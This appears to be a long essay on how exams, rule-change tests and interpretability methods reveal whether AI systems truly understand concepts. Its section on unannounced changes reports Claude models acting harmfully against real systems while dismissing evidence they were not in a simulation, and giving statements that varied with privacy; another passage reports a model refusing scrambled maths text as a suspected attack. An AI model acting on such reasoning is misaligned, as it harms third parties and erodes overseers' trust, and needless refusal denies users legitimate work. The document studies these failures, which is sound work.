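The published classification figures are twice the error rate. Random yes-or-no answers are wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate to make 1 correspond to chance. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, half of its guesses will be wrong, so twice the error rate is the share of questions on which it guessed. Critics complain that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to read. It does mislead in one respect, because it makes classification look like the models' worst task when they made fewer errors on it than on the other two. Anyone who wants a model to sort real examples needs the plain error rate, 27.5%. The generation and editing figures are already plain error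 rates, so halving them too would understate the failures.

A more serious weakness is that the study gives no failure rate for people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make these mistakes. Their argument is convincing when GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then tries to rhyme "out" with "soft". It is less convincing for the Reddit posts, because many people who can define a bias might disagree with the experts about whether a stranger is showing it.

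Another objection is that no sensible examiner would rely on a single definition. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this by simulating longer exams that required the definition plus several correct classifications. Models that passed the longer exams did only modestly better on ten further questions.

Their second procedure needs no human graders. A model answers a question from MMLU, and if the answer is right, it writes five related questions and answers them. The same model grades each answer in a separate query. The researchers also had models write slightly wrong answers, to detect models that approve every answer. In one example, a Claude model wrote a question about two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong.

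The average failure rate was 0.62, again after doubling, so the grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because each disagreement means that either the answer or the grade was wrong, and errors on which the two agree are not counted. This does not mean that at least 62% of the answers were wrong. Some disagreements may also be slips in reasoning about a harder question rather than misunderstandings of the concept.

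In a related check, the researchers asked models to produce an example or non-example of a concept and later asked them whether it was an example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the second most inconsistent of nine models on this check, but it had the lowest failure rate on the MMLU procedure. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most consistent, but its failure rate on the MMLU procedure was 0.66. If both procedures measured how well a model grasps concepts, they would probably rank the models more similarly.

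### Later models

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now well behind the best ones. Several 2026 experiments tested newer models for similar gaps, but none repeated the original benchmark.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. On one type of task, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing than at judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. Each nearly closed the gap on one simple type of task, but both still had a large gap on code.

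Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested whether models recognize a correct definition. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were better at catching false definitions than at accepting true ones. Most seemed to look for reasons to reject a definition, which makes their success with the false ones less impressive, since a system that rejected everything would catch them all. Claude Opus 4.6 instead often accepted a definition after identifying a problem with it.

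*PetroBench* (2026) tested models on petroleum engineering. The models' definitions mostly scored higher than the human-written reference answers, but the models got only 84 to 196 of 300 multiple-choice questions right. Grok 4.2 had the lowest multiple-choice score and tied for the highest short-answer score. However, other models graded the written answers and may have rewarded fluent prose.

The gap also varies widely between tasks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model recognized characters' mental states in 99.4% of cases on one benchmark but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying that knowledge, such as predicting behaviour. On a second benchmark the gaps never exceeded 8.5 percentage points, and on a third a Qwen model did slightly better at the harder task. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application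 Gap?* (2026), a study of agents in the game Minecraft, concludes that frontier models' difficulty in applying general knowledge is "rapidly shrinking" and that working out what they need to find out is becoming the larger problem. A current model that defines a concept correctly may therefore still fail to apply it, though not necessarily 40% of the time.

### An empty facade or poorly coordinated abilities

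Queloz and Beckmann argue that there is "not *nothing* behind the facade" of a correct definition, although the name "potemkin" suggests there is nothing. GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme correctly and, when asked, said that "out" does not rhyme with "soft", so it had the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge didn't control what it wrote.

In people, the abilities to explain a task, do it and spot errors in it tend to go together, and the principles a person cites usually guide what she does. A language model contains many mechanisms working in parallel, and a different one may support each ability. When a model can explain a task but fails to do it, its behaviour alone can't show whether the mechanism for doing the task is missing, or is present but inactive, misapplied or overridden by a worse one.

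This seems a better description of the rhyme example than an empty facade, and it fits the finding that step-by-step prompting and similar measures close part of the gap in applying knowledge of mental states. If the model has the knowledge, a developer may only need to train it further or add a second query that checks the first. But passing the exam still doesn't show that the model will perform well. A publisher who needs an ABAB poem gets a bad one on either account, and Queloz and Beckmann agree that a good explanation doesn't guarantee good performance.

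### A medical exam compared with real users

An exam can also miss abilities that have little to do with knowledge of the subject. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on what the patient should do in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Participants imagined being the patient, chose what to do and named the conditions they had considered. Most had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

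When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants with a model named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

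The transcripts suggest why performance dropped so much. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than random picks from the model's suggestions. Part of the final drop came from these shorter lists, because an answer counted as correct if any condition on it matched. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

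The researchers also gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the approximate pass mark of 60%, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario that fewer than 20% of its users got right. Exam scores and results with users were largely uncorrelated. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and includes the right answer among the options, so it can't measure whether a system asks about a symptom the patient forgot to mention, or whether the patient can tell which of the system's suggestions to take seriously. The researchers also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients played by a language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results for each scenario had no relation to those of real people.

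Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, so bad communication is not the whole explanation. They were much better at identifying which illness a patient might have than at judging whether she should call an ambulance, which is a different ability.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its figures are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot would fail. Participants were also acting out written scenarios and were not ill. Newer models will probably do better on the exam, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether people using them will also do better. To find out, a hospital would have to test the model with people.

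### Whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to

The medical trial is a test of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Such checks are uncommon. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Although 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

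Human exams and other existing material supplied at least some of the questions in 38.2% of the benchmarks. Reusing questions is convenient, but they may have features that made sense only for people. The review's example is the AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score may not predict how a model handles larger ones. Published exams may also have appeared in a model's training data. The Science News article *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* reports that reordering the options in a benchmark like MMLU can change a model's performance.

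When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement was only moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference. But the main shortfalls are large enough that correcting modest coding errors would not remove them.

An exam also covers only what somebody thought to ask. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and other web sources. Flagship models score above 90% on MMLU, but in a random sample the sources supported only 68.4% of the claims. The sources contradicted about 1% and could not settle the other 30.5%. The unsettled claims may be obscure truths or plausible inventions, and a high MMLU score doesn't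 show which.

### What a pass can justify

Most US states require aspiring lawyers to have a law degree and pass a character check as well as the bar exam. The exam can leave many abilities untested because a person who knows the law can generally also notice that a client has left out a date, and ask for it. Passing the exam doesn't show that a model has these untested abilities.

Exams are also becoming too easy to distinguish between models. OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% on MMLU in December 2024, which effectively exhausted the benchmark according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*. By mid-2026, developers evaluated their flagship models mainly on long tasks that the models carry out as agents. A pass is less informative when an exam is easy. In the earlier delegation example, if 98% of the structure-tracking systems and 90% of the shortcut systems pass an exam, a pass raises the expected accuracy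 from 0.89 to only 0.894, and a fail lowers it to 0.83.

An exam like this is useful as a first screen. A company choosing a system for legal research can reasonably drop systems that fail questions on the relevant law, unless the question format or a fixable setting caused the failure. It still has to test the systems that pass on the actual work.

Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer can give some weight to a system's exam pass if the question resembles those on the exam and a mistake would do little harm or be easy to catch. This applies to a law student checking her grasp of a standard doctrine, but not to a client with an unusual dispute. A pass alone should not justify delegating work to the system unless that work consists of questions like those on the exam, with the facts already supplied. If members of the public will use the system directly, the medical trial is a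 strong reason to test it with such people first.

A regulator can require a model to pass an exam before approval, alongside evidence from use, but should not approve it on the exam result alone. Under rules on dangerous knowledge, a pass on a demanding exam may be enough to justify temporary restrictions and closer testing, even if nobody yet knows whether the model could help a person use that knowledge in a laboratory.

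## Does the system still succeed when the facts or rules are changed?

The work people give a system tends to become less like the tests it has passed. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to assess applications and then raises its income limit from £20,000 to £22,000. The model's training data may contain many documents that give the old limit. Counterfactual generalization is continued success when the facts or rules of a task differ from those usual in training. Evaluators test for it by deliberately changing a rule.

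### Building a test from addition

The evaluator starts with a task that models already do well, such as adding two-digit numbers, and changes one rule, for example by switching from base 10 to base 9. The only digits are then 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 makes 6, and the answer is 63, where ordinary arithmetic would give 62. The steps are the same in both bases, so the changed task should be about as hard as the original.

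The sum 12 + 13 is 25 in both base 9 and base 10, so a right answer doesn't show which base the model used. If the evaluator draws two-digit base-9 numbers at random, about 24% of the sums have the same answer in both bases, and a model that ignored the instruction to use base 9 and added in base 10 would still get those right.

A low score is ambiguous too, because the model may have misread the instruction. The evaluator therefore adds an easier question whose answer depends on the rule, such as which number follows 28. The answer is 30 in base 9 and 29 in base 10. A model that answers 30 here but gives 62 as the sum has understood the new rule but failed to apply it. The evaluator then compares the model's accuracy on the two versions. If it gets 98% of ordinary sums and 97% of base-9 sums right, its way of adding probably covers both. If it gets only 40% of base-9 sums right, much of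 its accuracy on ordinary sums came from something specific to base 10.

### The original eleven tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, introduced this design for language models. They describe a task as a function

$$f_w : X \to Y$$

where x in X is an input, y in Y is the correct output and w is the set of conditions that hold, such as the number base. An ordinary test keeps w fixed and draws new inputs. Wu and colleagues changed w in eleven tasks. For example, they had models write programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and draw houses upside down.

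GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 consistently did worse on the changed versions, though usually better than chance. Models that did well on the ordinary version of a task also tended to do well on the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite, which seems fair.

The study's best evidence that familiarity mattered is that every model did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but which programmers use far less often. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 for bases 9, 11 and 16 but didn't close it. These models are long out of date, and the study now matters mainly for its method.

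### Changes that should make no difference

Evaluators need to test changes that should alter a model's answers, such as a new rule, as well as irrelevant changes that should not affect its success. A model that ignored every change would pass a test made up only of irrelevant ones.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a children's puzzle in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They gave GPT-4 four versions that differed only in the numbers, 60 times each. It was almost always wrong on one version and almost always right on another. Models did not have this trouble with control questions about the same family, even when asked for the total number of girls, which is also M + 1. The models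 could evidently read the puzzle and add one, so their difficulty was in seeing that every girl in the family is the brother's sister. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on average, but the accuracy of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still fluctuated from version to version.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the AIME mathematics competition without changing the numbers. They used 14 transformations, such as spelling each word backwards or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid, and the prompt always explained how to undo them. On average, GPT-5.4's score fell by 7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 10%, while the scores of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, fell by up to 55%.

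The frontier models' results are good evidence that their mathematical ability doesn't depend on the usual layout. The failures are harder to interpret. Gemini scored 98% when the text snaked across the grid horizontally and 65% when it snaked vertically. The mathematics was identical, so Gemini probably had trouble reading the text. The open-weight models had at most 120 billion parameters, and newer or larger ones might do better. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 41.7%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it treat such text as an attack. A refusal would worry someone delegating work much less than a wrong answer, because a person can see the refusal and take over the task.

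### Rules that conflict with habit

Reasoning models now make few mistakes when a rule is simply reversed. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) describes a football shootout with changed rules, such as a team scoring by missing the net or the lowest score winning. Working out the winner takes the same counting as under the normal rules. The two reasoning models tested, both from 2025, were right every time, and the other models were right about 90% of the time.

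Atomic chess, a much more demanding test, keeps the board, pieces and notation of chess, but a capture also destroys the neighbouring pieces. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions under both sets of rules. On average, the models' moves reduced the player's chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under standard rules.

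The researchers chose each position so that the best move in ordinary chess would be a severe blunder in atomic chess. The ratio therefore describes only positions selected for this conflict. A companion paper, *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, reports that the effect is hidden without this selection. Similarly, most of the benefits office's applicants fall on the same side of both income limits. Only the results for those who earn between £20,000 and £22,000 show which limit the model is using, and an average over all applicants could hide a complete failure on that group.

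The companion paper also reports that performance collapsed when the prompt left out the rule, so the models were making some use of it. More reasoning effort reduced the gap but didn't remove it. Co and Konuganti use the term "unpropagated refutation" for a recurring pattern in which the model correctly works out that a move is bad under the atomic rule and then plays it. GPT-4o's failed rhyme was a similar case. A third paper of theirs, *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, argues that the pattern is a safety problem for agents whose operators set rules that conflict with the models' habits.

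Following the rules of a game is also a less demanding test than playing it well. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* describes a small model, trained only on standard chess, that consistently made legal moves on boards and in variants it had never encountered, so it would have passed an evaluation that checked only whether its moves were legal.

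### Removing the right answer from a medical exam

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 medical questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. In those questions, a model can no longer find the right answer by picking an option that often appears alongside the symptoms.

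All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from about 3 to 19 points.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, made the same substitution with 16 models and found drops of 10% to 93%. Models trained specifically for reasoning lost much less, while a model's size was a poor predictor of its drop. Several large models scored below chance. Random guessing would score at chance, so these models must have favored wrong options or avoided the new one.

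Bedi and colleagues conclude that a system whose accuracy drops from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in a clinic, where unfamiliar cases are common. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the changed question is harder. A candidate can usually pick the best of several options without being sure of it, but choosing "None of the other answers" requires confidence that every other option is wrong. Clinical cases also don't come with a list of options. The result is a strong reason to discount a high MedQA score, but weaker evidence about how a model will handle an unusual patient.

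### What would have happened instead

A more direct way to test predictive understanding is to ask what would have happened if one fact had been different. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) contains 2,377 short scenarios with requests of this kind. In one, a surgeon sees a clear fracture of the thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation. The model has to rewrite the story as if he had recommended physiotherapy instead. His recommendation can't affect the bone, so the fracture should stay in the story and the staff should be baffled by his advice. Claude Opus 4.7 instead wrote that the bone was intact.

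The task was to trace the effects of recommending physiotherapy to this patient, but the model described a situation in which doctors usually recommend it. Confusing a recommendation's effects with the circumstances that usually lead to it can be dangerous, as it would have been with the network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Frontier models averaged 53.94% on the benchmark. Raghavan and colleagues averaged the results over three phrasings of each request and checked that people agreed with their intended answers, which reduces the worry that a human editor might also change the scan to make the story plausible.

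Newer models have the same difficulty with open-ended questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second but were still far from perfect. All six did better on science and technology, where stable mechanisms often govern the consequences.

### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues give a model a little new training and examine how it extrapolates, a method they call an inductive bias probe. A few examples are always compatible with many patterns, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some of them over others. If a model has learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples of forces should lead it to Newton's law.

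They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best summarized them, they got a different and nonsensical one for each of five samples. In one formula the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and not on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

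This comparison is somewhat unfair. The path of a light planet around a heavy sun barely depends on the planet's mass, so the transformer couldn't have inferred that mass, which the comparison model was given. But when Vafa and colleagues used pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave the transformer some of the answers for each path, the resulting formula was still wrong.

They ran a simpler version on the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Let φ(x) be the board after the moves x, and m̂(x) the model's yes-or-no prediction after a little training on some new question about boards. The probe measures two probabilities over many such questions:

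$$P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Two measures, scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, test whether a model treats identical boards alike and whether it tells different boards apart. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.703 on the first and 0.624 on the second, while the same network without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843. The trained model predicted legal moves about 90% of the time, but training had not made it more inclined to rely on the state of the board. It tended to group together boards that allowed the same next moves.

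A probe of this kind can only test for a structure the researcher has thought of. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers limited to the last two observations learned a Newtonian model, while those that could use 100 learned a Keplerian one, which describes the shape of the whole orbit. So a transformer that fails to recover Newton's law may still have learned something true about orbits.

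Accurate prediction therefore isn't enough to meet predictive definitions of understanding. The orbit model anticipates how planets move under the usual conditions, which is only half of the definition. That is sufficient for finding next month's positions, but working out what would happen if a passing star pulled a planet off course requires a model that represents forces, and the R² of 0.9999 doesn't show that this one does.

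### When nobody announces the change

Most of these tests state the changed rule in the prompt. In deployment, a system may have to notice for itself that something it was told is false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes security exercises in which the prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access. A configuration error gave the models access, and they acted against real systems.

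The model Claude Mythos 5 kept finding signs that it wasn't in a simulation and explaining them away. Anthropic later showed each piece of output on its own to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question in the other 27%. The two situations aren't quite comparable, since Anthropic asked the copies directly, but that can hardly explain why the model described outputs as simulated about 72 times as often as it treated them as real. The model could recognize the evidence, but the context led it to interpret that evidence differently.

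Anthropic also reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan and added stronger signs that the target was real. As in atomic chess, the model drew the right conclusion but didn't act on it. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

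It is debatable whether this was a failure of understanding. Anthropic calls it misalignment, specifically biased reasoning and recklessness. In July it said the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated, but it has since withdrawn that claim because the claim relied on what the models said they believed. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was private (27% of the time, compared with 13%), which suggests that its statements didn't simply report its beliefs. Someone deciding whether to delegate to the system needs to know that it didn't change course, but the reason matters more to the developer, who has to fix the problem.

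Reminders also quickly became less effective. When Anthropic inserted a message limiting the task to named systems, the model stopped 90% of the time if the message came last, but only 40% of the time if three of the model's own turns followed it. A company therefore shouldn't rely on a correction given early in a long task.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30% of runs in a replica of the scenario, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models acted harmfully only after saying that the replica was a simulation, which it was. The result therefore can't show whether they would have given up that belief if it had been false.

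### Whether the comparison is fair

Critics of these tests often say that the changed tasks are simply harder. Wu and colleagues accept that this is sometimes true and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Sums in base 9, for instance, have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. But sums in base 8 have even more digits, and the models did better in base 8 than in base 9. The objection is even less plausible for Alice's family, where only small numbers changed, but it is more serious for atomic chess, because a player has to work out the explosions as well as the captures.

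Difficulty can also change by accident. Albright and colleagues found that models did worse at absurd football when the prompt included worked examples. But they took the questions for that condition from the half that models most often got wrong, so the harder questions may explain the drop, rather than the examples.

Another objection is that people also do worse under unfamiliar rules. A strong chess player would surely blunder in her first games of atomic chess. Wu and colleagues reply that people could probably adapt given enough time, but they didn't measure this. An employer choosing between a system and a person should give both the changed task, because a drop in the system's score is no reason to prefer a person whose score drops just as far.

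Leakage of published questions into training data is harder to deal with. Nezhurina and colleagues found signs of this when they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on versions of the Alice problem from before and after its release. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that removing the correct option lowered scores more on public questions than on private ones, which suggests models had partly memorized the public ones.

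Evaluators can generate new questions for every test. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan ask models to count repeated symbols, a task with an unlimited supply of questions. Over a hundred model variants counted perfectly up to some point, far short of their advertised input length, and then switched to guesses such as 500 or 1,000. For several models, changing the repeated character or the separator changed the point at which they failed.

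A model can't memorize the answers to new questions, but it may have practised the same kind of task. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Alice problems, its performance rose from zero to strong across the variations. A developer could likewise train a model on millions of base-9 sums. A perfect score would then show that the model can add in base 9, but would reveal little about how it handles an unfamiliar rule. To test that, the evaluator has to keep the rule itself secret until the test.

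### What a pass can justify

A pass is evidence that the system can handle the kind of change tested, which may be narrow. One version of DeepSeek-R1 handled the inverted football test perfectly, while DeepSeek-R1's results still fluctuated on the questions about Alice's family. A company that expects its prices, forms or legal limits to change should therefore test the system on those changes, concentrating on cases where the old and new rules give different answers.

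A company can sometimes delegate work to a system that fails this test. Suppose the system is right in 98% of familiar cases and 70% of changed ones, and the job requires 95%, as in the earlier example. Delegation is still worthwhile on average if changed cases are less than about 11% of the total. If the company can recognize those cases in advance, it can send them to a person and delegate the rest. The benefits office could do this with applicants whose incomes fall between the two limits.

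A user can run a small version of this test to help decide whether to trust a single answer. For example, a lawyer who has asked a model whether a claim is too late can ask again with the key date moved to the other side of the deadline. If the conclusion stays the same, she has good reason to distrust the first answer. If it changes, she has some evidence that the model used the date, though it may still have the law wrong.

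A regulator could reasonably require a system to pass tests with secret, newly written rule changes before approving it for work in which conditions change. The regulator should also check whether any failures were errors, refusals or trouble with the format. When a regulator is deciding whether to restrict a model as dangerous, a failed test offers little reassurance, because a model that can explain a known method for making a pathogen more dangerous is a risk even if it can't adapt the method to new conditions.

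## What can be learned by intervening on a model's internal representations?

Exams and tests with changed rules assess a model only by its answers. Anyone with a model's weights can also record its activations while it works, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. This research, called mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. It might be able to distinguish a system that tracks structure from one that uses shortcuts, even if both have the same track record.

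### Reading a representation and changing it

The usual first step is to train a probe, a small program that predicts some property from a model's activations. A researcher might run a model on thousands of questions about dates, save the activations, and fit a simple formula that predicts the month from them. If the formula also works on new questions, the activations carry information about the month. But this is only a correlation, and the model may not use the information. Beckmann and Queloz point out that any system that predicts text efficiently will contain states that correlate with whatever produced the text, so a state that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge isn't necessarily a representation of it.

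A probe can mislead by finding a structure that the model doesn't use for the task in question. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model probably doesn't work out which month is six months after August by moving six steps around this circle. The circle is present where the model reads the word "August". But the model combines August with six at the last token of the question, in layer 18, and the probes could not reliably find a circle at that token until layers 22 to 25.

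To find out which representations a model uses, researchers suppress a representation, amplify it or swap it for another, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. In one experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge representation in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the representation can change what the model writes, although such strong activation may have effects that never occur in ordinary use.

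Replacing one representation with another allows a more exact prediction than suppressing it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. If the model first works out that the state is Texas, then replacing its representation of Texas with that of California should make it answer Sacramento, and it did. Suppressing a representation might change the answer just by damaging the model, but damage alone would be unlikely to produce Sacramento.

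### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention replaces activations in a model with those from the same model's run on a different input. Suppose a network always adds three numbers correctly. It might add the first two and then the third, or start with the last two. Testing its answers could not show which method it uses, because both methods always give the same answer.

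A researcher who suspects that a certain group of activations holds the sum of the first two numbers can run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 1, and copy that group from the second run into the first. If she is right, the group now holds 9 instead of 3, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the group holds the sum of the last two numbers, the network should answer 1 + 6 = 7. If the network doesn't use the group at all, it will still answer 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

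Causal abstraction extends this idea to whole algorithms. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched with parts of the network so that changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part. Researchers measure the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

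A variable seldom has neurons of its own, so researchers usually look for directions in the space of activations. Feucht and colleagues used a method that learns a matrix R whose columns are k such directions. If h_o stands for the activations on the original question and h_c for those on the other question, the new activations are

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

The term Rᵀh measures how far the activations extend along each of the k directions. The formula therefore replaces only the part of the original activations along these directions. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. Just before the neurons of layer 18 acted, swaps of the month or the number worked more than 95% of the time. Just after, the success rate for month swaps fell by about 80 percentage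 points, which suggests that the model had begun to combine the month and the number into an answer.

### A diagnosis that passes through the disease

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model to complete a sentence naming the one other symptom worth asking about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name.

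The model could have reached this answer without identifying any disease, since medical texts about pregnant women with high blood pressure often mention visual disturbances. Or it could have identified preeclampsia and then picked another of its symptoms. To find out, the researchers built a replacement model, which approximates Claude's computation using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They used it to draw an attribution graph, which shows which features activate which. In this graph, features for the pregnancy and, less strongly, the blood pressure activated a group of preeclampsia features, and these activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a rival diagnosis, were also active.

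Because the graph describes the replacement model, it provides only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested this hypothesis by inhibiting the preeclampsia features in Claude itself. The features for the disease's other symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer changed from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. If inhibition had merely damaged the model, we would have no reason to expect an answer that fits the rival diagnosis so well, so the result is good evidence that the original answer depended on a representation of preeclampsia.

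The evidence also comes from a single textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against using it to justify trusting medical answers without an expert. In another case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question was excellent, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

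The preeclampsia experiment therefore gives little reassurance to a doctor with an unusual patient. She also can't repeat it, because she has no access to Claude's activations. Even a complete trace of her own case would show only which disease the model represented, not whether the patient had it.

### An addition mechanism that also handles months

The connection between preeclampsia and visual disturbances doesn't help with any other disease. Queloz and Beckmann argue that broader trust requires a more general mechanism, and their best example is the one Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

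Most of the adding depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. When the researchers set these neurons to zero, the model's accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept the 28 and set all the others in the layer to zero, accuracy fell only to 86%.

The neurons work with circles, though not the circle of months. For a period T, the model represents a number n by the point

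$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

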